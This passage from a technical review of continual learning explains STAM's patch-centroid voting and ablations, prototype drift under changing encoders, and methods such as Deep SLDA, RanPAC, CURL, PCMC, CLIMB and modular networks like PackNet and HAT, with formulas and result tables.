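$$f_{x,c} = e^{-d(x,c)/\bar{D}_l}$$

Here $d(x,c)$ is the distance between them and $\bar{D}_l$ is the average distance between patches and centroids at level $l$. A perfect match adds 1, and a patch at the average distance adds about 0.37. The association between the centroid and class $k$ is that class's share of the total score:

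$$g_c(k) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X(k)} f_{x,c}}{\sum_{k'} \sum_{x \in X(k')} f_{x,c}}$$

where $X(k)$ contains the patches from images of class $k$ that selected this centroid. A centroid counts as class-informative if its strongest association is well above chance:

$$\max_k g_c(k) > \frac{1}{|L|} + \gamma$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ is a margin, which Smith and colleagues set to 0.15.

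Suppose there are two classes, and a centroid has a score of 3.0 for class A and 1.0 for class B. Its associations are 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 and 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25. Chance is 0.5, so the centroid needs an association above 0.65 to vote, and 0.75 is enough. Every test-image patch that selects this centroid votes for A with weight 0.75. If the scores had been 1.2 and 1.0, the stronger association would have been 0.55, too low for the centroid to vote.

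At each level, the votes for a class are averaged over all the patches, including those that cast no vote:

$$v_l(k) = \frac{1}{|M_l|} \sum_{m \in M_l} v_{l,m}(k)$$

where $M_l$ is the set of patches and $v_{l,m}(k)$ is the vote of patch $m$ for class $k$. STAM adds up the averages from the three levels and chooses the class with the highest total. Suppose that at the top level of a digit image, 10 of the 81 patches vote for 3 with a weight of 0.9, while 20 vote for 5 with a weight of 0.4. The 3 gets 9.0 / 81 = 0.11 and the 5 gets 8.0 / 81 = 0.10, so a few distinctive patches can outweigh many ambiguous ones. Because of the averaging, one 20-pixel patch also counts more than five times as much as one 8-pixel patch.

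The association is a sum over labelled patches, so it depends on how many labelled images each class has. If class A had 30 and class B had 10, a centroid equally typical of both would have an association of about 0.75 with A and would vote for A. Smith and colleagues avoid this by using the same number of labelled images for every class.

An old class can also lose votes even though its centroids are frozen. Suppose a class C arrives, and its labelled patches add a score of 4.0 to the centroid in the example. The associations become 0.375 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.5 for C. Chance is now 0.33 and the threshold is 0.48, so the centroid votes for C instead of A. To keep its accuracy on A, STAM needs other centroids that A does not share with C.

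STAM's features can also be used to cluster images without labels. Smith and colleagues describe each image by the set of LTM centroids its patches select, and compare two images by the overlap between their sets. If one image selects centroids 1, 2 and 3 and another selects 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four distinct centroids, so their Jaccard distance is 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the images using these distances.

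### The experiments

In the main experiments, each phase of the stream introduced two new classes, which did not appear in later phases. STAM received no signal when a phase ended. After each phase, it had to tell apart all the classes seen so far, which makes this a class-incremental test.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per phase | Labels per class | Patch widths in pixels | STM centroids per level |
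|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 8, 13, 20 | 400 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 47 | 2,000 | 10 | 8, 13, 20 | 400 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10, 14, 18 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 12, 18, 22 | 2,500 |

Smith and colleagues tested on 100 random images per class and averaged each result over three streams, with five sets of test images per stream.

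No existing method was designed for this problem, so Smith and colleagues adapted two: gradient episodic memory (GEM), a replay method, and Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a weight penalty. Both normally learn from labels, but here the networks were trained to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image, a common way of learning features from unlabelled data. The networks saw the stream once, and a nearest-neighbour classifier then used their features and the few labelled images to assign classes.

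Unlike STAM, both competing methods received information about when each phase began or ended. GEM also received a memory about the size of STAM's STM, which Smith and colleagues calculated as 285 images for MNIST, or 57 per phase. Their calculation used a largest patch of 18 pixels, but they list the actual setting as 20, which would have given GEM about 323 images. The difference is probably too small to matter.

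The choice of rotation prediction may matter more. A 0 or an 8 looks almost the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the correct rotation is unclear for some digits. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that deep networks are weaker when trained with only one pass through the data. Beating these versions of GEM and MAS shows that STAM suits this kind of stream better than two methods adapted from another setting, but not that clustering learns better features than a deep network can.

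These comparisons also differ from those in earlier versions. The preprint had six versions between April 2019 and May 2021. In the September 2019 version, Smith and Dovrolis did not compare STAM with any other method. In a 2020 workshop version, they compared it with unsupervised and self-supervised deep learning methods. The final paper compares it with GEM and MAS, and the results below come only from that paper.

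### Results on four datasets

Smith and colleagues plot their results over the course of the stream. On MNIST, STAM was consistently more accurate than GEM and MAS, and its accuracy fell less as new classes arrived. It was also consistently more accurate on EMNIST, where it had to distinguish up to 47 characters. On SVHN it was more accurate after the first phase, but by a smaller margin than on MNIST.

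STAM's results were weaker on the clustering test, which uses no labels. Smith and colleagues grouped the test images into twice as many clusters as classes seen so far and measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. On MNIST, STAM's purity stayed almost constant and well ahead of both rivals. On SVHN, its lead had mostly disappeared by the final phase, and on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 the three methods were about equal.

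All three methods classified CIFAR-10 poorly. STAM compares raw pixels, which are a poor measure of similarity, and this is a more likely cause than the low image resolution that Smith and colleagues suggest. SVHN images have the same resolution, and the joint training that Prabhu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 reached 74% in a single pass, though with a label for every image. *Patch-Based Contrastive Learning and Memory Consolidation for Online Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Taylor, Vassiliades and Dovrolis, 2024) describes the STAM group's next method, which clusters the output of a trained encoder instead.

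CIFAR-10 was also the dataset on which STAM forgot, with accuracy on some early classes falling sharply in later phases. On the other datasets, the number of LTM centroids jumped at the start of each phase and then levelled off, as STAM found the new classes and learned their features. On CIFAR-10, it jumped once at the beginning and then rose only slowly. Smith and colleagues conclude that STAM did not create enough centroids for the later classes. If old and new classes share centroids, the new classes take over some of the votes, as C did in the example above.

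Smith and colleagues also checked whether STAM's centroids are better than patches picked at random from the training images. Each centroid's strongest association with any class was significantly higher for STAM's centroids than for the same number of random patches, though CIFAR-10 left the most room for improvement. They did not report how accurately the random patches would classify images, so it isn't clear how much of STAM's accuracy comes from its learning rule and how much from comparing patches and counting votes. This matters because random features did so well in Prabhu and colleagues' tests of RanDumb.

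STAM performed well on much shorter streams, and tripling the unlabelled data from 20,000 to 60,000 images improved its performance only slightly, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the frozen LTM. The number of labelled images mattered much more, although STAM did better than chance with only one per class.

### Removing parts of STAM

Smith and colleagues removed or changed parts of STAM to see what each contributed. Without an LTM, STAM classified images using only its STM centroids. Removing the LTM made little difference in the first two phases, but accuracy dropped clearly in phases three to five. By then, new centroids had replaced those of the early classes, so STAM could recognise only recently seen classes.

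In another version, LTM centroids kept moving at the same rate as STM centroids. Accuracy was again much lower from the third phase on, though the loss was smaller than without an LTM. Once the old classes had left the stream, new classes pulled the old centroids towards their own patches. This is direct evidence that the fixed learning rate causes drift and that freezing the centroids remedies it.

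Removing the level with the largest patches lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the middle level as well lowered it a lot. The two upper levels also had the highest share of class-informative centroids, which makes sense because an 8-pixel patch of a digit often shows only a piece of a line. Smith and colleagues expect more levels to help with larger images that contain several objects.

In tests of STAM's settings on SVHN, neither the number of matches needed for promotion nor the margin $\gamma$ made much difference. Accuracy was about the same for any novelty threshold from the 90th percentile up. The size of the STM mattered most. A larger STM led to more LTM centroids and higher accuracy, with diminishing returns after about 1,000 centroids at the top level. Raising the novelty threshold also increased the number of LTM centroids, probably because STAM then creates fewer new centroids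 in the STM, so each one has more time to collect its 30 matches before STAM deletes it.

### How STAM meets the requirements

Smith and colleagues argue that STAM meets five requirements, nearly the same ones that Dovrolis listed in 2018. The evidence is strongest for online learning. STAM updates its centroids after every image, in a single pass, and can classify at any time without a separate training stage. It also works without task boundaries, which is a requirement on most of the other lists.

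Although STAM learns online, it needs a lot of computation because it compares each patch with every centroid at its level. With 3,000 LTM and 2,000 STM centroids per level, one SVHN image takes roughly a billion multiplications, and this number grows with the LTM. Smith and colleagues compared the memory use of the three methods but not their computation.

The ablations support the claim that STAM resists forgetting, at least on digits and letters. There is no equally good test of how far STAM falls short of joint training. Smith and colleagues also ran STAM on streams that mixed all the classes from the start, but they gave it an STM five times as large for these, so a comparison would not isolate the effect of class order.

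STAM only partly complies with the ban on old data. It discards every unlabelled image, and its centroids are averages, so recovering any one picture from them would be hard. But a centroid created in the fifth phase has no link to the classes of the first phase until STAM is given labelled images of those classes. Someone must therefore keep those images or supply new ones each time. In the SVHN and CIFAR-10 tests, this came to 1,000 labelled images by the end of the stream, which would be a fair-sized buffer for a replay method. All three methods in the comparison had these images, so this does not affect their ranking.

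In 2018, Dovrolis called for "bounded system size" and expected a full system to forget gradually. Smith and colleagues replaced this requirement with "expanding learning capacity" and gave the LTM practically unlimited room. STAM's STM is bounded, but its LTM has no rule for deleting or merging centroids, so a watermark that appears on 31 images can stay there permanently.

Some growth is unavoidable if the stream keeps bringing unrelated things to remember, as Chen and colleagues proved for their family of problems. But the growth may slow down. On EMNIST, the number of centroids for small patches jumped less often as more characters arrived, because the new characters consisted of strokes STAM had already learned. The larger patches, which matter most for classification, kept producing new centroids until the last few classes.

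The LTM is already large after ten classes. For SVHN, it held about 1.86 million values, the same number as in about 1,800 greyscale images. Smith and colleagues calculate that this takes up 33% as much space as the network in GEM and MAS, but they allow one byte for each centroid value and four for each network weight. If centroid values also took four bytes, the LTM would be about a third larger than the network. They note that a much smaller LTM, with about 1,000 centroids per level, would have been almost as accurate, and that merging similar centroids could save more space.

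Smith and colleagues argue for transfer but never measure it. Forward transfer could occur because later classes can reuse centroids from earlier ones, and backward transfer because a centroid learned later may fit an old class better than any existing one. Both are plausible, and the slower growth of the small centroids on EMNIST is indirect evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show that reuse makes learning faster or more accurate. A direct test of forward transfer would compare STAM's accuracy on the last two classes with that of a fresh STAM that had seen only those two. For backward transfer, one could test STAM on the first two classes alone, with the same labels, before and after the rest of the stream.

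## Clustering on top of a trained encoder

STAM compares patches by their pixels, which works for digits but works poorly for photographs. Later clustering methods therefore pass each image or patch through a neural network and cluster the resulting features. Training can make these features similar for similar objects, so distances between features measure similarity better than distances between pixels.

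A centroid made of learned features matches only the encoder that produced it, so if the encoder changes, the centroid may no longer match the same inputs. STAM doesn't have this problem because its centroids are made of pixels. An image's pixels never change, so a frozen STAM centroid always matches the same patches.

### When the encoder changes

Suppose an encoder turns each image into two features, and images of cats average (2, 0). The learner stores this centroid and discards the images. It then trains the encoder on ships, whose features average (2, 2). This training also changes the features of cats, which now average (1, 1.5). A typical cat is now 1.12 from the ship centroid and 1.80 from the stored cat centroid, so the learner classifies it as a ship.

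Researchers call this prototype drift and measure it as the distance between a class's stored average and its true average under the new encoder, which is 1.80 here. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that drift biases predictions towards the most recently trained classes. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) points out that a learner without old images cannot recompute the true averages exactly.

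A method that keeps training its encoder can try to estimate how the centroids of old classes have moved. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) picks images from the new task and alters them to stand in for the old classes. It uses the old and new encoders to learn how features have shifted, then corrects the stored centroids and covariances. The accuracy of this correction is limited by how well the altered images represent the old classes. Most methods avoid this estimation by freezing the encoder or by keeping something that lets them recompute the centroids.

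### Class averages on a frozen encoder

With a frozen encoder, the simplest classifier stores the average features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. When an image with features $z$ and label $y$ arrives, the learner updates that class's average $\mu_y$ and count $c_y$:

$$\mu_y \leftarrow \frac{c_y\,\mu_y + z}{c_y + 1}, \qquad c_y \leftarrow c_y + 1$$

This is online clustering with one centroid per class and a declining learning rate, so the order of the images doesn't matter.

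Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, improved on this by also recording how much the features vary. Their method, Deep SLDA, keeps one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together and updates it after every image:

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{t\,\Sigma + \Delta}{t+1}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z-\mu_y)(z-\mu_y)^\top$$

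where $t$ is the number of images so far. It then measures distances relative to this variation, much as the continual self-organising map (CSOM) does, so a difference in a feature that varies a lot counts for little.

Hayes and Kanan trained an encoder on 100 ImageNet classes, froze it, and then streamed the whole dataset once, class by class. They divided each method's accuracy by that of a network trained offline and averaged the ratio over the stream. Deep SLDA scored 0.75, iCaRL 0.69, and another replay method 0.78, although both replay methods kept training the whole network and went over the data repeatedly. Deep SLDA took 30 minutes and used about 1 MB for its covariance matrix, while iCaRL took 62 hours and used 3 GB for stored images.

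McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, started from a much stronger encoder, a vision transformer (a type of large image network) pretrained on ImageNet. They multiply its 768 features by fixed random numbers and apply a nonlinear function, which gives 10,000 new features $h$ per image. RanDumb, the random-feature baseline, does something similar with raw pixels. RanPAC then keeps two running sums:

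$$G = \sum h\,h^\top, \qquad c_y = \sum_{\text{images of class } y} h$$

The score of class $y$ for a new image is $h^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A linear classifier fitted to all the data at once by least squares would give the same scores. The output layer forgets nothing because $G$ and $c_y$ are sums, which don't depend on the order in which the data arrives.

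McDonnell and colleagues also trained a few extra parameters inside the encoder, on the first task only, to adapt it to the new kind of image. The table shows final class-incremental accuracy as they added each component. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and Cars contains photographs of car models.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
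| Nearest class average | 83.4% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| With the matrix $G$ | 87.0% | 67.6% | 62.2% |
| With random features as well | 89.0% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| With first-task adaptation as well | 92.2% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Joint training, output layer only | 87.9% | 72.0% | 51.7% |
| Joint training, whole network | 93.8% | 86.6% | 86.9% |

The complete method beats an output layer trained jointly on the original features, and on CIFAR-100 it comes close to joint training of the whole network. It needs no stored images, but it uses more memory than Deep SLDA because the matrix $G$ has 100 million entries, more than the network's 84 million parameters. McDonnell and colleagues count this memory as needed only during training, but a system that never stops learning has to keep $G$.

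*Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) stores several centroids for each class, because a class can contain different poses, colours or backgrounds. It freezes the encoder because, in preliminary experiments, replaying stored feature distributions stopped working once the encoder drifted.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, store a count, an average and a separate measure of variation for each class. They use CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and written descriptions in the same feature space. A covariance estimated from a few images is unreliable, so they blend each class's own estimate with the shared one:

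$$\Sigma_c^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{shared}} + \alpha\,\Sigma_c + \lambda I$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight the class's own estimate gets. TAP combines the resulting scores with a comparison between the image and a text description of each class. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared across nine datasets. However, its memory grows faster with the number of classes. Hayes and Kanan had ruled out separate covariances because 1,000 classes with 512 features would need 1,000 matrices of 512 by 512, or about 1 GB.

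### What a frozen encoder cannot see

All of these methods depend on the encoder already producing useful features for new data. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that RanPAC relies completely on a good general-purpose encoder. Benchmark results may overstate how well such methods work, since an encoder pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on photographs of the classes in ImageNet-R.

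Gallardo, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Self-Supervised Training Enhances Online Continual Learning*, tested the assumption by pretraining encoders on only a few ImageNet classes. The learners then trained on images from all 1,000 classes, one class at a time. REMIND, a replay method, freezes only the lower layers, so their features can't drift, and continues to train the upper layers on stored copies of those features. The table shows final accuracy over all 1,000 classes, after pretraining with labels.

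| Method | 10 pretraining classes | 50 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SLDA | 9.5% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Frozen encoder, output layer trained with replay | 9.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Frozen encoder, output layer trained offline on all data | 10.4% | 34.3% | 41.6% |
| REMIND | 19.8% | 39.4% | 45.3% |

REMIND beat even the output layer trained offline on all the data. With encoders this narrow, the features were the limit, so an output layer that forgot nothing would not have matched REMIND.

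Better pretraining reduces the problem. When Gallardo and colleagues pretrained on ten classes with SwAV, a method that learns without labels, Deep SLDA rose from 9.5% to 22.3%. But REMIND rose to 37.4%, higher than Deep SLDA reached with any encoder they tried. Current encoders are trained on far more than 100 classes, so the problem matters less for everyday photographs. It still applies to specialised images such as those in Cars, where RanPAC remained nine percentage points below joint training of the whole network.

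### CURL: a mixture that replays itself

If the encoder has to keep learning, the learner needs a way to keep its clusters consistent with the encoder's changing representations. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) introduced CURL, an early method designed for streams with no labels and no known task boundaries.

CURL is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image $x$ into a short random code $z$ and then rebuilds the image from the code. The codes form clusters, each with its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The network estimates the probability $q(k|x)$ that the image belongs to cluster $k$, and training maximises approximately

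$$\sum_k q(k|x)\Big[\log p(x|z_k) - \text{KL}\big(q(z|x,k)\,\|\,p(z|k)\big)\Big] - \text{KL}\big(q(k|x)\,\|\,p(k)\big)$$

The first term rewards the network for accurately rebuilding the image from $z_k$, a code drawn for cluster $k$. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term keeps an image's code close to its cluster. The last term discourages the network from always choosing the same few clusters.

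When CURL models an image badly, it puts the image in a small buffer. Once the buffer is full, CURL adds a cluster, copies the parameters of the existing cluster that best fits the buffered images, and briefly trains the new cluster on them. Each new cluster adds only about 10,000 parameters, but all clusters share an encoder and decoder with about 2.5 million parameters, which change when CURL trains on new images.

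CURL protects the shared part with generative replay, using a periodically saved copy of itself as the generator. The copy chooses a cluster, draws a code from it and decodes the code into an image. Rao and colleagues tested CURL on the MNIST digits, one class at a time, and labelled each cluster with its most common digit.

| When CURL saves a copy | Accuracy | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no replay) | 45.4% | 56 |
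| Ten times per digit | 49.1% | 38 |
| Just before adding a cluster | 57.8% | 35 |
| At each change of digit | 77.7% | 25 |

If CURL saves copies too often, each copy has already begun to forget, and its generated images pass the errors on. Saving a copy just before adding a cluster requires no information about boundaries. In this test, doing so closed less than a third of the gap between the second and last rows, although Rao and colleagues think it largely recovers the lost performance. It did better, at 64.9%, when the digits changed gradually.

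Adding clusters during training also improved accuracy. CURL reached 77% when it grew to 25 clusters, compared with 51% when the number was fixed at 25. But CURL needs many passes over the data, which rules it out for online learning.

### PCMC: clustering while awake, retraining while asleep

PCMC, the successor to STAM, keeps STAM's patches and two-part memory but clusters the output of an encoder. Taylor and colleagues kept the patches because different classes share parts that a learner can reuse, such as the tyres of a fire engine and an ambulance, and because parts vary less than whole objects. Pictures of dogs' noses, for example, resemble one another more than pictures of dogs do.

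They train the encoder by contrastive learning, which requires no labels. The method makes two altered copies of each patch, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. It then trains the encoder to give both copies similar features and other patches different ones. For a pair $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

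where sim is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, the sum runs over the other patches in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If a patch has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, and 0.2 and 0 to two others, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the fraction is 0.67 and the loss 0.41. If one of the others is a lookalike with a similarity of 0.7, the loss rises to 0.70, so lookalikes give the encoder more to learn from.

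PCMC alternates between two phases. While "awake", it clusters incoming patches much as STAM does, with the encoder fixed. The difference is that it stores the patches themselves along with each centroid. During "sleep", it does the following:

1. It retrains the encoder for 300 epochs on all the stored patches, old and new.
2. It passes the first patch stored with each centroid through the new encoder and uses the result as the centroid's new position.
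3. It deletes the patches in short-term memory and randomly removes some from long-term memory, mostly from centroids that hold many.

The second step solves the drift problem. A patch's features change when the encoder does, but PCMC can always recompute them from the patch, which stays the same.

Taylor and colleagues built two streams of 40 classes, one from ImageNet and one from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. PCMC trained offline on ten classes, then received the other 30 two at a time. Like STAM, it used a few labelled images (100 per class) only to link centroids to classes. The table shows how average accuracy over the stream varied with the maximum number of patches per centroid. Memory is measured in whole images, each equal to four patches.

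| Patches per centroid | ImageNet-40 memory | ImageNet-40 accuracy | Places365-40 memory | Places365-40 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,647 | 54.7% | 4,383 | 51.6% |
| 20 | 8,819 | 59.7% | 8,660 | 55.7% |
| 30 | 13,250 | 59.9% | 14,618 | 55.5% |

Accuracy levels off at about 20 patches per centroid. Skipping the random removal made memory about 30% to 50% larger but raised accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The stores are still large. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 images per class, so 8,819 images would be about a sixth of the stream if it used every image in its classes.

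Taylor and colleagues also varied the sleep schedule. Removing sleep altogether hurt performance far more than any other change. Sleeping in the middle of every second task worked better than sleeping at the end of every task, probably because the encoder can then help form better centroids for the rest of the task.

On ImageNet-40, with the same type of encoder, PCMC averaged 56.6% accuracy and SCALE, which replays whole images, averaged 30.4%. Taylor and colleagues gave SCALE the same pretraining classes as PCMC and as much memory as PCMC had at the end. However, SCALE trains much less, and its accuracy fell to 16.3% with a larger encoder, which they attribute to too few training steps. Their own baseline is a fairer comparison because it retrains during sleep like PCMC, but it stores random whole images. It reached 51.6%, so most of PCMC's lead over SCALE seems to come from the long retraining,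 and clustered patches add about five points.

PCMC learned new classes quickly after each sleep, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't completely avoid catastrophic forgetting. When it had trouble with a pair of new classes, its accuracy on past classes also suffered as soon as the next pair arrived.

### CLIMB: a fixed memory that chooses what to replay

CLIMB, by Lefebvre and colleagues, replaces PCMC's growing memory with one capped at 2,500 whole images. It trains the encoder continuously in a single pass over the stream, without PCMC's sleep phases.

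CLIMB groups new images into up to 100 short-term centroids. A centroid that collects 30 images moves to long-term memory, which holds up to 60 centroids. When long-term memory is full, CLIMB merges the two most similar centroids and keeps 30 of their images, chosen at random. If the total exceeds 2,500 images, CLIMB cuts every short-term centroid back to the single image that started it.

Each training batch combines ten new images with 128 from memory, half from each of its two parts. After each step, CLIMB moves the centroids of the replayed images towards their new features, so the centroids follow the encoder without a sleep phase. It also distills on the replayed images, using a slowly updated average of the network as the reference.

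CLIMB uses its centroids only to choose which images to keep, not to classify. Lefebvre and colleagues evaluate the encoder with a linear probe. The table shows final accuracy for 100 classes divided into 20 or 100 tasks, with equal limits on stored images and on cumulative backward passes. CLA-E and CLA-R replay the most recent images and use two forms of distillation, and MinRed keeps the images that are least alike.

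| Method | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 100 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 52.9% | 50.2% | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| CLA-E | 51.0% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| CLA-R | 49.9% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 42.3% |
| MinRed | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Shuffled data | 53.9% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

CLIMB leads on ImageNet-100, and its advantage over CLA-E grows from about two points to more than three as the tasks get smaller. When each task has fewer classes, a buffer of recent images covers fewer classes too. On CIFAR-100, CLIMB only ties with MinRed in final accuracy, and its one clear lead is in average accuracy over the stream with 20 tasks. Its lead on ImageNet-100 is also less consistent with SimSiam, a different way of learning without labels.

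Lefebvre and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of CLIMB on ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks, keeping the training budget the same.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory, no distillation | 22.6% |
| Centroid memory only | 50.8% |
| Complete CLIMB | 52.9% |
| Most recent images, with distillation | 51.0% |
| Least similar images (MinRed), with distillation | 51.0% |
| Random sample of the stream (reservoir), with distillation | 48.6% |

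Memory raises accuracy by 28 points, but most of this gain comes from replay, since every other buffer reached at least 48.6%. Organising the memory into clusters adds only about two points over the best alternative, though CLIMB's centroid memory does as well without distillation as the other buffers do with it.

The clusters may help because they supply similar images for contrastive learning. The random sample contained the most varied images and gave the worst result, so variety alone is not enough. CLIMB's images formed the tightest and best-separated groups while still covering the whole stream.

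All the methods also showed positive backward transfer. With CLIMB, accuracy on earlier ImageNet-100 tasks rose by about three points on average between learning them and the end of the stream. Deep SLDA can't make this kind of gain because its frozen encoder never improves its features for old classes.

### The return of stored images

STAM stored no images, and Smith and colleagues made this a requirement of the problem it was meant to solve. Its successors, which clustered trained features instead of pixels, did store images.

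| Method | Encoder | What it keeps from the stream | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAM | None, compares pixels | Averaged patches | Grows |
| Deep SLDA, RanPAC | Frozen after initial training | Class averages or sums and one shared matrix | Grows slightly with each class |
| CURL | Keeps training | A copy of itself that generates images, and a small buffer | Grows slightly with each cluster |
| PCMC | Retrains during sleep | Original patches | Grows |
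| CLIMB | Keeps training | Up to 2,500 original images | Fixed |

A centroid protects old knowledge only while the encoder's features stay the same. If they change, the learner needs stored examples to recompute the centroid and to stop the encoder from forgetting. The learner still uses clustering to choose which examples to keep, but replay prevents most of the forgetting. Neither PCMC nor CLIMB would therefore suit a household robot that is not allowed to store pictures of people's homes.

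An encoder can be trained further without storing images. Tran, Neftci and Wybo (2025), in *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning*, give each new class a small set of numbers that scale and shift the network's signals so that the class stands out from the others. They freeze and keep these numbers. Later, using only new images, they train the shared weights so that the unadjusted network produces the same features as the adjusted versions, including those for old classes.

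On CIFAR-100, this method beat comparable methods when labels were scarce, even when only 1% of the images were labeled. However, it trains for hundreds of epochs on each group of 20 classes and must be told when a new group begins, so it is not an online method.

Taylor and colleagues suggest another way to avoid keeping original images, which is to store only patch features and train a decoder to rebuild the patches from them. Lefebvre and colleagues also propose compressed features or a generator as future work, but note that drift would again become a problem.

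## Modular networks that keep old parameters fixed

A method that clusters on top of a frozen encoder keeps its old knowledge, but the encoder never learns new features. Modular networks also freeze their trained parameters, but they use new or unused parameters for each new task. A frozen part of a network always computes the same output for the same input, so it cannot forget.

Separate networks for each task cannot forget, but their total size grows with every task and they share nothing. Modular networks are meant to reduce both problems by letting new parameters use the features that old ones compute. The connections run only from old to new, because a connection in the other direction would change the old outputs.

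### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, which they call a column. After the first column learns the first task, they freeze it and add a second column with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it, and also the output of the corresponding layer in every earlier column. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

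$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $W$ contains the column's own weights, $U$ contains the weights of the links from earlier columns, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the weights of the newest column and of the links into it. If an old feature is useless for the new task, the weight of the link from it can shrink towards zero.

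As columns are added, the links come to hold most of the parameters. The second column needs links from one earlier column, the third from two, and so on, so $k$ columns need $k(k-1)/2$ sets of links, which is 45 for 10 tasks and 4,950 for 100. Rusu and colleagues add small layers called adapters, which compress the features of all earlier columns to the width of one column. This helps, but the compression still needs weights for every old feature. With 100 units per layer, it has 90,000 weights per layer in the tenth column and 990,000 in the hundredth. Rusu and colleagues also found that the network used only a fraction of each new column, and that this fraction shrank as columns were added, so later columns could probably be smaller.

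*Progressive Neural Networks* tested agents that learned one video game after another, and measured the area under each learning curve as a percentage of what a new network achieved on the same game alone. On altered versions of Pong, a progressive network with two columns reached a median of 169%, compared with 160% for fine-tuning a network trained on the earlier game. On Atari games the medians were 112% and 110%. Progressive networks therefore transferred about as well as fine-tuning, which erases the old skill.

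Some of the benefit came from the extra size. A control whose first column had random, frozen weights still reached 131% on Pong, but only 95% on Atari.

### Dividing one network with masks

A network of fixed size can also keep tasks apart if each task uses only some of its parameters. A mask records which ones.

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) trains a network on the first task and then prunes it, setting the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero. It briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, then freezes them. For the next task, it trains the pruned weights while using the frozen ones unchanged, then prunes again. A mask saved for each task restores the network as it was when that task was learned.

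PackNet added three small datasets, of birds, cars and flowers, to a network trained on ImageNet. Training only a new output layer for the cars gave an error of 56.4%. PackNet lowered it to 15.8%, close to the 14.0% of a separate network. The network for all four tasks took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. The first pruning raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%, and the error did not rise again.

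The free space shrinks quickly. If each round frees 75% of the weights it has just trained, the first task keeps 25% of the network, the second 18.8% and the third 14.1%. After ten tasks, only 5.6% of the weights are free.

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learn the masks during training instead. Their method, HAT, gives every unit a value between 0 and 1 for each task and pushes these values towards 0 or 1. A penalty on using new units saves space for later tasks. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the highest values that two connected units have had in any earlier task, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight between them by

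$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j)$$

If old tasks used both units, the factor is 0 and the weight cannot change. If they used only one, the factor is 1 and the weight can change without affecting those tasks, because the other unit is switched off in all of them.

Serrà and colleagues compared methods by training networks of about 7.1 million parameters on eight image datasets, one after another. A score of 0 means a network did as well as joint training, and −1 means it did no better than guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and EWC −0.25. Progressive networks cannot forget, so they scored below 0 because they learned the tasks less well when they had to divide a fixed number of parameters among eight columns.

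*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduces SupSup, a method that keeps a network's random initial weights fixed and learns only which connections to keep for each task. This works because a large random network contains a huge number of subnetworks, and some of them perform well. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks, SupSup reached 89.6% accuracy using 195 MB, given the task each input belonged to. A hundred separately trained networks reached 92.6% but took up more than 10 GB.

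Unlike progressive networks, the mask methods add little or no storage for a new task beyond its mask. But PackNet and HAT have a fixed number of weights to allocate to tasks, and SupSup never trains its weights.

### Libraries of reusable modules

Another design divides a network into blocks of layers, called modules, and keeps every trained module in a library. Each task uses a path, which is a choice of one module for each position in the network. Related tasks can share modules, so the library does not have to grow with every task.

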